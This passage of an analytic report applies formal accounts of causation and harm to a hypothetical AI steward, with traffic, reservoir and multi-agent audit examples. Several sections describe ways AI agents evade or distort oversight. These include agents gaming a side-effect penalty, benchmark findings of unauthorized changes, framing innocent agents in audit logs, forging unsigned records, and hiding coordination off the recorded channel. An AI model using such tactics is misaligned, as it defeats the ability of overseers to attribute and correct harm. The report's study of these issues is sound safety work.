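The choice of causal test also affects the people around a steward. In a case from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his men to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, only the leader is a cause of the death, because the death depends on his decision alone. Under CNESS, each gunman is also a cause. If people obeyed a steward's order to do something terrible, the modified definition could clear all of them.

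The steward's leaving the laboratory open satisfies both of Beckers's conditions. It caused the leak, and closing the laboratory would have reduced the chance of one. But any reduction is enough, so the steward would also have been responsible if it had put the chance at one in a billion. Beckers therefore adds a degree of responsibility of his own, different from Chockler and Halpern's. It compares the act with the best alternative, the one that makes the outcome least likely and, among equals, gives the agent the smallest chance of being a cause:

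d = (increase in the probability of O) + α × (increase in the probability of causing O).

The weight α has no fixed value, and a decrease in the probability of causing O counts as zero. For the laboratory, both increases are 0.02 given the beliefs the steward held, so d is 0.02(1 + α). Given the beliefs it would have had after an inspection, both increases are 0.9, so d is 0.9(1 + α). For an all-knowing steward, d is 1 + α for both the leak and the coffee.

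The measure does better at distinguishing between agents. Suppose the laboratory has its own safety officer, who overlooks half of all faults, while the steward overlooks one in a hundred. Each knows the other's record, both have seen the warning sign, and neither follows it up. The steward could expect the officer to fail half the time, so its inaction raised the chance of a leak by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The officer could expect the steward to catch nearly everything, so his inaction raised the chance by only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The steward's degree of responsibility is therefore fifty times the officer's. Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people judge similarly. When an outcome needs two acts, people hold the agent who acted out of character more responsible. The drawback is that a dependable steward lowers everyone else's responsibility for carelessness, which gives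 them less incentive to be careful.

The rule that deals with the firing squad is harder to accept for omissions. Suppose a second laboratory with the same virus leaks at the same moment, and the steward knows beforehand that nothing can stop the second leak. Closing the first laboratory would not have made the outbreak any less likely, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's figure is 0. Beckers's is 0.9α, because the steward could have avoided being one of the causes. Perhaps a marksman should refuse to fire even if the prisoner will die anyway, but it is much less clear that a steward should use a crew to close a laboratory just so that somebody else's leak is the only cause.

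Beckers does not claim to have defined blame, which he thinks also depends on whether the outcome was harmful and what the alternatives would have cost the agent. He also leaves out responsibility that comes with a role, such as a captain's for everything that happens on the ship. If a civilization gave its steward that kind of responsibility, the steward would be answerable for the leak regardless of what it believed, but also for every minor failure, such as a late train.

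### Later work

Later research has extended parts of this approach. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) gives a new account of actual causation that allows for models whose equations leave some outcomes open. He plans a probabilistic version, which would suit a filter that fails partly by chance. Mu and Najib consider agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they would incur. A steward would do roughly the same if its designers gave it one of these measures to keep low. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) offers another graded measure of responsibility for probabilistic models and places it in the same family as the earlier ones.

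*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) raises a more basic challenge, about the control condition. It argues that systems built on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. On this view they use probabilities to turn inputs into outputs and have no intentions or commitments, although people can still judge the outputs as right or wrong. Beckers deliberately requires only a minimal kind of agency, so the two positions may partly concern different things. If the challenge succeeds, a steward of that design is not to blame for the leak, however high its score. But its decision to do nothing still left the chance of a leak at 20 in a thousand when a cheap sensor would have cut it to 5. A regulator could use that difference as a reason to change the steward's instructions, and to ask why the people who wrote them had not required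 a sensor.

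## Traffic control that affects everyone: responsibility when there is no inaction

The steward that overlooked the laboratory failed to act, but a steward that runs a city's traffic lights is always acting. Suppose it retimes every light each minute to keep traffic moving. One morning a driver called Ana gets a green light slightly early, and a van hits her car. Two other drivers narrowly miss each other without noticing. A man gets home four minutes later, and he and his wife conceive a different child than they otherwise would have.

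Let T be the number of the timing plan the steward chooses at 8.02. A is the number of seconds after 8.02 at which Ana reaches the junction, and B is the same for the van. They crash (K = 1) if they arrive within a second of each other (|A − B| ≤ 1). Three of the steward's many plans are enough for the example.

| Plan | Ana arrives (A) | Van arrives (B) | Crash (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (actual) | 30 | 30 | 1 |
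| 38 | 34 | 34 | 1 |
| 39 | 32 | 30 | 0 |

Setting T to 39 prevents the crash, so T = 37 is a but-for cause of it, with degree of responsibility 1. The choice of plan is also a but-for cause of the near miss and of the birth of that particular child. This choice is something the steward did, so it stays on the list of causes even if we deny that omissions are causes or ask whether a missing act was a near possibility. An article in the charter saying that the steward is not expected to act doesn't remove it either, since the steward acts under every plan.

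Ordinary drivers affect strangers in the same way. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of a drive to the grocery store, which slightly delays other people on the road and can change who is later born. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but that doing good is no better than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that if our everyday acts lead to many harms and many benefits in the long run, people who hold this view should try to do as little as possible. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* adds that this follows even if we expect the harms and benefits to be the same whether we act or not. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future.

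A steward could not avoid affecting people by doing as little as possible. If it left the lights on plan 37 all day, that plan would still affect who meets whom, and switching the lights off would change more lives than any retiming.

### Whether the chain of causes breaks

The plan caused Ana to arrive when she did, and her arrival at that time caused the crash. Causation is transitive if A causes C whenever A causes B and B causes C. If it isn't always transitive, the steward may not have caused the later events in chains like this one.

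Causation is sometimes not transitive. Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* discusses a patient whose doctor treats him on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not. A second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor not to treat him, and that kept him alive. But Monday's treatment did not keep him alive, since he would also have lived if only Tuesday's doctor had treated him. In another example, a dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite caused the left-handed press, which caused the explosion, but the bomb would have gone off without the bite.

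Halpern works out when but-for causation carries through a chain. Suppose X₁ = x₁ is a but-for cause of X₂ = x₂, which is a but-for cause of X₃ = x₃. Then X₁ = x₁ is a but-for cause of X₃ = x₃ exactly when there are values x₁′, x₂′ and x₃′, with x₃′ different from x₃, such that

- [X₁ ← x₁′] X₂ = x₂′, and
- [X₁ ← x₁′, X₂ ← x₂′] X₃ = x₃′.

The condition requires that some change to the first event would change the last event through what lies between them. This is the but-for test applied directly to the first and last events. The steward is ubiquitous because it passes this test for nearly every event. We did not infer its effects from causal chains, so they still count as its effects where transitivity fails.

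The traffic model allows few exceptions. If the steward could choose only between plans 37 and 38, changing the plan would delay Ana and the van equally, and they would still crash. The choice would then be a but-for cause of when Ana arrived, but not of the crash. If the steward could also choose plan 39, the choice would be a but-for cause of the crash too.

Halpern also gives two conditions that together guarantee transitivity. Each possible value of X₂ must be produced by some setting of X₁, and every causal path from X₁ to X₃ must pass through X₂. The dog bite fails the first condition, because the bomber would press the button whether or not the dog bit. A steward with thousands of timing plans comes much closer, because it can produce almost any pair of arrival times for Ana and the van. If we treat that pair as a single variable, the second condition also holds, because the plan affects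 the crash only through that variable. Greater control therefore makes failures of transitivity rarer.

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the steward's plan can count as a cause of the crash even when the steward has only plans 37 and 38 and the crash is unavoidable. If we hold the van's arrival at its actual value of 30 and switch to plan 38, Ana arrives at 34 and they don't collide.

Causation is not always transitive, and this rules out some undeserved credit. In *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens describe a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved him, but it is absurd to say that the boulder saved him. Likewise, a steward whose timing sends a lorry towards a pedestrian gets no credit for her survival when she jumps back. Beckers and Vennekens also propose that when each link in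 a chain is a dependence, the first event causes the last if and only if the last depends on the first. Ana's crash depends on the plan, so the plan still counts as a cause.

*Transitivity and the ontology of causation* argues that it is very hard to stop everything from causing everything else, partly because causal chains we want to keep separate pass through the same events. The steward's control system connects chains in this way across a whole city. If a pedestrian presses a crossing button and the system adjusts forty junctions in response, a crash two miles away may depend on that press. Shared infrastructure therefore gives pedestrians some of the steward's causal reach, though they know far less about what will follow.

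### Harm measured from a default

Even if the steward causes nearly everything, it may harm far fewer people. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add three things to a causal model: a variable O for the outcome, a utility u between 0 and 1 for how good each outcome is for the person concerned, and a default utility d. The act X = x harms the person if there is some alternative x′ such that

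- H1. the actual outcome has a utility below d, and
- H2. doing x rather than x′ caused the actual outcome rather than a better one for that person.

It *strictly* harms the person if, in addition,

- H3. the outcome that would really have followed from x′ is no worse than the actual one.

"Caused" here follows the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, adapted to compare one alternative with another. H2 and H3 can differ because that definition lets us hold other variables fixed, so the better outcome in H2 need not be what would really have happened.

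Suppose Ana's injuries leave her with a welfare of 4 out of 10, or u = 0.4. We could compare this with three alternatives. If no steward had ever existed, the city would have had worse roads and hospitals, and her welfare would have been 2. If the steward had stopped acting at 8.02, the lights would have gone out and she would have died in a pile-up, which counts as 0. The charter requires all the lights at a junction to stay red for three seconds between one green and the next, and plan 37 cut this to one second to clear a queue. Under plan 39, which kept to the rule, Ana would have been unhurt, with a welfare of 6.

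| Baseline | Default utility | Is 0.4 below it? | Did the steward harm Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steward ever existed | 0.2 | no | no |
| The steward stops acting now | 0 | no | no |
| The steward follows its charter | 0.6 | yes | yes, strictly |

H2 holds in every row because plan 39 was available and better for Ana, so the verdict depends only on H1. This will be typical of a ubiquitous agent, since it nearly always has some option that would have been better for a particular person. Whether it harmed someone then depends almost entirely on whether that person ended up below the default.

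The default is there to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no claim to them, so the default is that he goes without, and Batman has not harmed him. On a simpler account with no default, an act harms people whenever some alternative would have left them better off, so the steward would harm nearly everyone it stops at a red light.

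"Following the charter" could set the default in two ways. Suppose the steward keeps the three-second gap the next day, and another driver, Ben, has a crash that some other plan would have prevented, leaving his welfare at 0.4 as well. If the default is the welfare he would have had under the charter, it is also 0.4, and the steward has not harmed him. If the charter guarantees each person the welfare of an uninjured life, the default is 0.6, and the steward has strictly harmed him. Under this second default, a steward that reduced the city's crashes from twelve a day to five could still harm five people a day, though perhaps no plan would have spared all of them.

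*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default *action* instead of a default utility, so an agent that takes the default action never harms anyone. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor can follow the guidelines exactly and still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. Their objection seems right, but it means that finding harm does not establish fault. A regulator could record that the steward harmed Ben and that the steward did what it was supposed to do.

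Richens and colleagues reply that the definition of strict harm is essentially their own, except that it compares the act with every possible default action, takes the worst result, and then applies a cut-off. This difference matters more for a steward than for a doctor choosing between two drugs. With thousands of plans to compare, almost everyone would have done better under some other plan, so the cut-off almost entirely determines who counts as harmed.

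The result also depends on which options the model includes. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that hits a safety fence, injuring its passenger Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. If the only options are hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

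The steward could similarly submit a model in which its only options were plan 37 and switching the lights off. Even with the default at 0.6, the harm to Ana would no longer be strict, because she would also have died with the lights off. If the model also had no separate variable for the pile-up, there would be nothing to freeze, and her death would not count as harm at all. A regulator should therefore ask for the full list of plans the steward could have chosen.

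A steward can apply the definition before it acts, by predicting each plan's outcome for each person. But Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether an act causes harm is at least as hard as deciding causation.

### People who would not have existed

The figure of 2 for a city without a steward applies only if Ana was born before the steward took over. If it took over earlier, she would almost certainly not exist without it, because her parents would not have met or would have had different children. We could not say how well off she would have been. The charter baseline avoids this problem because it changes only what the steward did that morning.

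The child whose conception depended on plan 37 is a harder case. Suppose his life has a utility of 0.4, and the charter sets the default at 0.6. H1 holds, but H2 requires an outcome that would have been better for him, and under the other plans he would never have been born. Unless we say that not existing would have been better for him, the steward did not harm him by choosing plan 37. This seems right, but a test that only compared his welfare with the default would count him as harmed.

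### Choosing the least harmful plan

If a steward compares its plans in pairs to find the one that harms the fewest people, the comparisons can form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A.

We can get the same result with traffic. Suppose plan P gives three drivers welfare of 3, 1 and 2, plan Q gives them 2, 3 and 1, and plan R gives them 1, 2 and 3. Switching from P to Q makes two of the three drivers worse off, as does switching from Q to R or from R back to P. If we rank plans by how many people each switch harms, every plan is worse than one of the others, although all three give the same total welfare.

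Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking options by expected utility instead, which cannot produce a circular ranking. Comparing every plan with one fixed default also avoids circularity, because each plan then has a single count of people who do worse than they would under the default. But pairwise comparison remains in use. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures an action's harm rate as the proportion of people who do worse under it than under a reference action, even when the action is better on average. This catches losses that an average hides, but the ranking can become circular if the reference changes from one comparison to the next.

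### The search for a baseline in AI research

Engineers met a similar problem when they tried to stop AI agents from causing unnecessary damage. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty at each step from the reward of an agent that learns from rewards. The penalty was proportional to the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. They tested several baselines in small simulated worlds.

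One possible baseline is the state in which the agent started. In one of the simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi cannot be undone, so some agents using this baseline took the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was. A steward with this baseline would have a reason to stop people from making any lasting change.

An inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never done anything. This fixes the sushi problem but creates another. One agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. Some versions learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. In Ana's city, this baseline would be a city that never had a steward. If the steward had once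 saved somebody's life, it would be penalized for as long as that person lived.

Krakovna and colleagues got better results from a stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues also used. This baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna's group compared the futures that would follow if the agent then remained inactive. They combined the baseline with relative reachability, which measures how many possible states have become harder to reach, so that breaking a hundred vases is penalised more than breaking one. The combination avoided both kinds of bad behaviour.

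The stepwise baseline corresponds to "the steward stops acting now", and it has the same weakness. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this with a car on a winding road. If the car does nothing it will crash, so it is not penalized for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if switching off the lights would have killed Ana, the stepwise baseline makes her injuries look like an improvement. They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but said that this is hard to define without referring to the particular task. A charter is one way to define it.

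Measuring the distance between states is also difficult in a city. Every timing plan makes some future people possible and permanently rules out others. Relative reachability counts each possibility that a plan rules out, so it might give plans 37 and 39 nearly the same penalty, even though only one injures Ana.

Later work kept parts of this approach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, partly because it guarantees that an agent is never penalized for doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues that penalizes changes in how well an agent could pursue various other goals. The paper replaces the method's fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during use, and gives formal guarantees on how often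 violations occur. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent with one that always hands its decisions to a human. For traffic lights, that would mean comparing how Ana fared with how she would have fared if a human had controlled the lights.

Some recent tests of AI agents instead check whether the agent stayed within its instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven leading models on 201 office tasks and found changes the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. On tasks with built-in traps, the rate was 8.4% even when the instructions were clear. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to use aggressive or out-of-bounds methods when they met obstacles on long computer tasks. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed over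 95% of their tasks but did so safely only 37% of the time.

Judging an agent by what its user authorized is close to judging a steward by its charter, and it doesn't require imagining a city with its traffic lights off. But an office assistant has a user who can say what it may change. Ana never authorized the steward to shorten the red lights, and nobody could have asked her every minute. The charter has to protect people like her, who bear the side effects but gave no instructions.

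### Concurrence and occasionalism

Theologians had to explain how creatures could be responsible for anything if God is active in every event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Occasionalism* describes the question as how divine activity relates to creatures' natural causality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conservationists held that God created the world and then, apart from miracles, left it to run by its own powers. Few Christian or Islamic theologians accepted this, and the more important dispute was between concurrentists and occasionalists.

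Occasionalists denied that creatures have any causal power. Nicolas Malebranche, the most famous occasionalist according to Adams in *Malebranche's Causal Concepts*, claimed in 1675 that only God is a genuine cause. On this view, what we call natural causes are only the occasions on which God acts. Applied to the city, the view makes the steward the cause of every crash, and even a drunk driver has no causal part in his own. Like the but-for test, it doesn't let us distinguish one event from another, and it also doesn't let us distinguish one agent from another.

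Concurrentists, including Thomas Aquinas, held that God and creatures both contribute to each effect. God's contribution is general, and the creature gives the act its particular character. Aquinas compared this to limping, where the power to walk produces the movement and a crooked leg makes it uneven.

We can express something like this with the contrasts that Beckers and colleagues use. Suppose a drunk driver runs a red light and hits another car. Let G = 1 if the steward keeps the roads and signals working, and R = 1 if the driver runs the light. The journey takes place only if G = 1, and it then ends in a crash if R = 1 and safely if R = 0. Both G = 1 and R = 1 are but-for causes of the crash, with degree of responsibility 1. But R = 1 rather than R = 0 caused a crash *rather than a safe journey*, while G = 1 rather than G = 0 caused a crash *rather than no journey*. The driver therefore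 accounts for the journey ending badly, and the steward only for its taking place.

This answer suits much of what a steward would provide, such as electricity, open roads and signals that work the same way for everybody, but not the retiming of lights each minute for particular vehicles. Choosing plan 37 rather than plan 39 caused Ana's crash rather than a safe journey, so the steward's contribution was as particular as any driver's. Ana and the van driver had both obeyed their signals, and the defect, or crooked leg, in this case was the one-second gap.

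A steward could make its contribution more general by publishing a timetable in advance and applying it regardless of who was on the road. That would make it easier to hold drivers responsible for their own crashes. But the steward could no longer hold back cross traffic when it saw a drunk driver approaching a red light, and some people would die who could have been saved.

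## Many copies acting over time: attributing outcomes in multi-agent AI systems

The steward that retimes a city's lights could run as many copies at once, each with its own task, and a steward looking after a whole civilization would probably need a great many. So far, this report has usually used a single variable for whatever the steward did. With many copies, whoever builds the causal model has to decide whether to give each copy its own variable, and that choice can change a degree of responsibility by a factor of hundreds.

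### Seven hundred copies and one reservoir

Suppose 700 copies of the steward look after a reservoir. A faulty instruction tells each of them to add a dose of some chemical, and one dose is enough to make the water undrinkable. Let Xᵢ = 1 if copy i adds its dose and D = 1 if the water is spoiled. Then

D = max(X₁, X₂, …, X₇₀₀).

All 700 copies add a dose. If one had held back, the other 699 doses would still have spoiled the water. A copy's dose becomes decisive only if all the others hold back, so k = 699 and each copy has degree of responsibility 1/700. If only one copy had added a dose, its degree of responsibility would have been 1.

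Now suppose an arsonist lights a fire, and any one of the 700 copies could have sent a crew in time. With Vᵢ = 1 if copy i sends a crew,

D = H × (1 − V₁) × (1 − V₂) × … × (1 − V₇₀₀).

No copy sends one. Setting any single Vᵢ to 1 would save the warehouse, so k = 0 and every copy has degree of responsibility 1, however many copies there are.

If the fire is large enough to need three crews, and three copies direct one crew each, the equation is D = H × (1 − V₁V₂V₃). A copy's decision matters only if the other two send their crews, so k = 2 and each copy has degree 1/3. But we could also describe the three copies as one agent that either fights the fire or doesn't. The equation is then the familiar D = H × (1 − V), and the agent's degree is 1.

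| Case | Degree of each copy | Degree if the copies are one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 700 copies do a harm that one would have done | 1/700 | 1 |
| 700 copies do a harm that needed all 700 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of 700 copies could have stopped the harm | 1 | 1 |
| Three copies had to act together to stop the harm | 1/3 | 1 |

If a harm needs m copies and n copies contribute, each contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(n − m + 1). If a rescue needs r copies and none acts, each copy's degree is 1/r, however many copies exist. Adding copies therefore dilutes responsibility for harm when more copies contribute than are needed, but not for harm that any single copy could have stopped. To lower its degree of responsibility for omissions, a steward would have to make each rescue need more copies, for example by requiring a hundred to agree before any crew leaves the station.

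The 1/700 degree of responsibility makes more sense as an engineering measure than as a measure of blame. Chockler and Halpern describe using such degrees to check computer programs. If a program must reach a certain condition at some point, and it does so at three different points, each has degree 1/3. They report that many low degrees usually mean either that the specification is incomplete or that the program has redundant parts. At the reservoir, a degree of 1/700 is a warning that repairing one copy would achieve nothing. It is a poor reason to treat the copies leniently. Chockler and Halpern themselves cite a principle of American tort law under which a wrongdoer's responsibility is not reduced because someone else also caused the injury.

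### One agent or many

The definition does not settle whether the three copies at the fire are one agent or three. Two facts favour counting them as one: they run the same program under the same instructions, so they would usually reach the same decision from the same evidence, and engineers can retrain them or switch them off together. But the copies may receive different evidence. If only copy 212 had received a report that the fire was spreading, a single variable for all the copies would hide where the failure happened.

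A model can include both the instruction and the individual copies. Let P = 1 if the faulty instruction is in force at the reservoir, with Xᵢ = P for every copy. Setting P to 0 prevents all 700 doses, so the instruction is a but-for cause with degree 1, while each copy's degree is still 1/700. A regulator can see from these degrees that the instruction needs fixing. If the instruction had been sound and a single copy had malfunctioned, that copy's dose would have had degree 1 and the instruction 0. P could also stand for a habit that all the copies learned in training.

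Another option is to keep a variable for each action but add up the actions that belong to the same agent. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) does this with a version of the Chockler–Halpern degree. An agent's degree is the largest value of m/k over all the causes it takes part in, where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. Three copies at the fire get 1/3 each if they are separate agents, but a single agent that controls all three crews gets 3/3 = 1. So this version of the degree also depends on who counts as one agent.

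### When later copies respond to earlier ones

Copies also act one after another, and later ones react to what earlier ones have done. Triantafyllou and his co-authors study this with a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which several agents act step by step, each sees only part of the situation, and chance partly determines what happens next. They turn it into a causal model by treating all the chance as exogenous variables, which makes it possible to rerun an episode with the same chance events and one action changed. But several causal models can fit the same probabilities and imply different outcomes for the changed action, so the choice of model can again change the verdict.

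They argue that the usual definitions overlook why agents act as they do. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a man's water or in his wine. He chooses the water, the assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the man dies. If we keep the poison in the wine but move the antidote there, the man lives, so all three Halpern–Pearl definitions count the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, even though the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink was unprotected. Adding normality doesn't solve the problem, because if we rank worlds in which the antidote meets the poison as less normal, the death has no cause at all, not even the poisoning.

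Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore start from a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome, then check what each agent knew when it acted. An action is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered world. Otherwise it belongs to the contingency. This test clears the bodyguard, while the assassin's action remains part of the cause. It would also clear a steward that has one crew and sends it to guard a city's north gate, where an attacker sees it and goes to the south gate instead. It would not clear a steward with enough crews for both gates, because guarding both would have stopped the attack whatever the attacker saw.

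Another of their examples is more troubling for a steward with copies. An assassin poisons a man's water at the first opportunity, and would have done so at the second if he had missed the first. Under the m/k rule his degree of responsibility is only 1/2, while a less determined assassin who would have tried only once gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own backup actions out of k, which raises the more determined assassin's degree to 1.

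The correction works only if the backup actions belong to the same agent. Suppose one copy of the steward spoils the reservoir, and 699 later copies would each have done so if the water had still been clean. If the copies are one agent, its degree of responsibility is 1, but if they are 700 agents, the copy that spoiled the water has degree 1/700, although nobody else touched it. The original 1/(k + 1) rule avoids this result because the later copies did nothing, and holding them at their actual values requires no changes.

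To see how much such details matter, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a card game in which two agents play as a team against two opponents, and searched for the plays that caused the agents to fail to win. Even a five-round game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of a cause and a witness. In most six-round games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified two or more of the two agents' 12 plays, judged by the condition about what agents knew. Correcting for such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change in any game ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the method. The search also assumed that the agents' strategies and all the luck in each game were known, which would seldom be true for a regulator investigating a real failure.

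### Computing verdicts from signed records

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system of the same name that works from records of what agents actually told each other to do. They designed it for factories and warehouses where AI planners command fleets of robots. Every agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it means to have. Audita seals the messages into a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. When something goes wrong, it proceeds in three steps:

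- It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order to a robot that somebody had already locked.
- It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining commands. Each one gets the grade 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the size of the smallest cause containing it and |W| is the number of other variables held fixed.
- It reruns the episode without the supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

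This amounts to the NESS test as long as an extra harmful command or another missing safeguard can never prevent the harm. Du and Chen prove that in such models a command belongs to some Halpern–Pearl cause exactly when it is a NESS cause. All their scenarios meet this condition, but Ana's crash doesn't, because delaying only one of the two cars prevents the collision and delaying both does not.

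An omission also gets a variable, but only if the agent had a registered duty to act. Suppose a supervisor must order a halt when a person enters a robot's path. The supervisor sends no order, and the robot hits the person while following a proper command that another agent gave earlier. With c for the command and h for the missing halt, the equation is D = c × h. Both agents have grade 1, but only the supervisor broke a duty. Audita finds an agent culpable only if it broke a duty and has a grade above 0, so the agent that gave the command is involved in the accident but not culpable.

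Like the charter in the normality ordering, the register of duties keeps the supervisor's silence on the list and everybody else's off it. Du and Chen require each duty to be checkable from the messages an agent sent and received. This requirement excludes "Do not cause harm" and so avoids the circularity that such a rule creates. But if no registered duty covers warehouse fires, the model has no variable for the steward's failure to send a crew, and a regulator who wants the plain but-for finding has to add one.

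Audita does not solve the problem of copies. Du and Chen prove that an agent can't lower its grade by splitting one command into several parts that are all needed. However, an agent can lower its grade by sending redundant commands. If it sends three commands, any of which would have done the harm alone, the smallest cause contains all three, so its grade is 1/3 instead of the 1 it would get for sending only one. The m/k rule would give it 1 in both cases. Audita would still find all 700 copies culpable if each broke a duty at the reservoir, but each would have a grade of 1/700.

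### How well Audita did

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner sets up the task, three solvers work on it, an aggregator combines their answers by a declared rule, and a verifier checks the result. The researchers introduced faults and measured each method's error, the total difference between the degrees it reported and the correct ones.

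| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, told the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, not told the right answers | 0.159 |

The experiment defines "correct" by the Chockler–Halpern degree, limited to agents that broke a duty. It is therefore good evidence that Audita computes this notion accurately, but little evidence that the notion is the right one. The methods Audita beat were built to measure something else. The Shapley value had a lower error than Audita with the smallest language model tested (0.041 against 0.111).

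In 138 of the 145 harmful incidents, a solver and the aggregator were both causes. Du and Chen had not predicted this result, which is the most interesting one for a steward. (They report it as 95–98% of incidents, but their own counts for the three sets of problems range from 91% to 98%.) The aggregator would have prevented nearly every bad outcome by doing its duty, so it was a but-for cause of nearly all of them. A steward with a broad duty of protection is in the same position on a much larger scale.

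The tests on physical accidents used a simulated facility, with incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita assigned exactly the correct degrees of responsibility in all 579 harmful cases drawn from a varied set of 1,002. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, it assigned no blame, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed the answer "NONE". In 74 further cases, a robot struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent a required halt. Audita attributed the harm only to that omission. When the list of suspects left out whoever should have sent the halt, the language models blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs.

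None of the 42 real accidents involved redundant causes like the 700 doses. When several things had gone wrong, each had been necessary for the accident. Du and Chen took the redundant cases from legal and philosophical writing instead. Copies that follow the same faulty instruction would probably make such cases much more common.

Changing the duties while keeping the causal facts the same reversed 69.8% of the verdicts on culpability. Whoever writes a steward's duties would therefore strongly influence whether it is ever at fault. Du and Chen also prove that no duty checkable from the record alone can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every honest mistake that did harm. Audita clears the honest mistakes, so if a steward reasoned carefully about a dam, got it wrong and flooded a valley, Audita would report that the steward was involved but not culpable.

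### Making somebody else the cause

Agents can manipulate causal findings without altering the record. In an attack that Du and Chen describe, one agent gives a harmful command if and only if another has sent its usual, harmless message. The harm would not have happened without that message, so the innocent agent really is a but-for cause. In a variant, another cause would have produced the harm anyway, and the attacker removes that cause so that the harm depends on the victim. In all 600 simulated incidents, the attacks raised the victim's grade to 1. Audita never found the victim culpable, because the victim had broken no duty, and it identified the attacker every time.

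To identify the attacker, Audita compares an agent's actions with a reference policy declared for that agent. A ubiquitous steward could shift causation in this way onto almost anyone. For instance, it could withdraw a safeguard from a factory on the day a tired caretaker was on duty, and his ordinary slip would then be decisive. Catching this would require a declared policy for when the steward keeps its safeguards running, so the charter would have to supply that baseline too.

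The protection against tampering also depends on who keeps the record. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts, but signed records were unaffected. Deleting entries made Audita report a wider range of possible grades, which always included the correct one. An outside body would have to hold copies of a steward's sealed record, because a steward that controlled both the recorder and the signing keys could write any history.

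Some coordination leaves no record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel, 0.157 of the responsibility was no longer visible, although Audita still did not attribute responsibility to the wrong agents. Copies of a steward might not even need a hidden channel to coordinate, because two copies with the same instructions can each work out what the other will do.

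Audita's advantage over other methods also depends on rerunning events. On 184 written logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, while language models did so 41.3% to 51.1% of the time. Nobody can rerun a society with one decision changed, so a regulator would need a simulation, and the steward might be the only one able to build a good one. Audita also needs a definite moment at which the harm occurs, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. There would be no such moment if people slowly forgot how to run their water supply because a steward did it for them.

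### Working out responsibility before acting

Audita investigates harm that has already happened. Mu and Najib, whose method divided the blame for a crash between two self-driving cars, want agents to consider responsibility when they choose a strategy. They add degrees of responsibility to a logic for stating what a group of agents can achieve and with what probability. A program can then check whether a statement in this logic is true of a given system. They also show how to find strategies that balance each agent's rewards against the responsibility it would bear, so that no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

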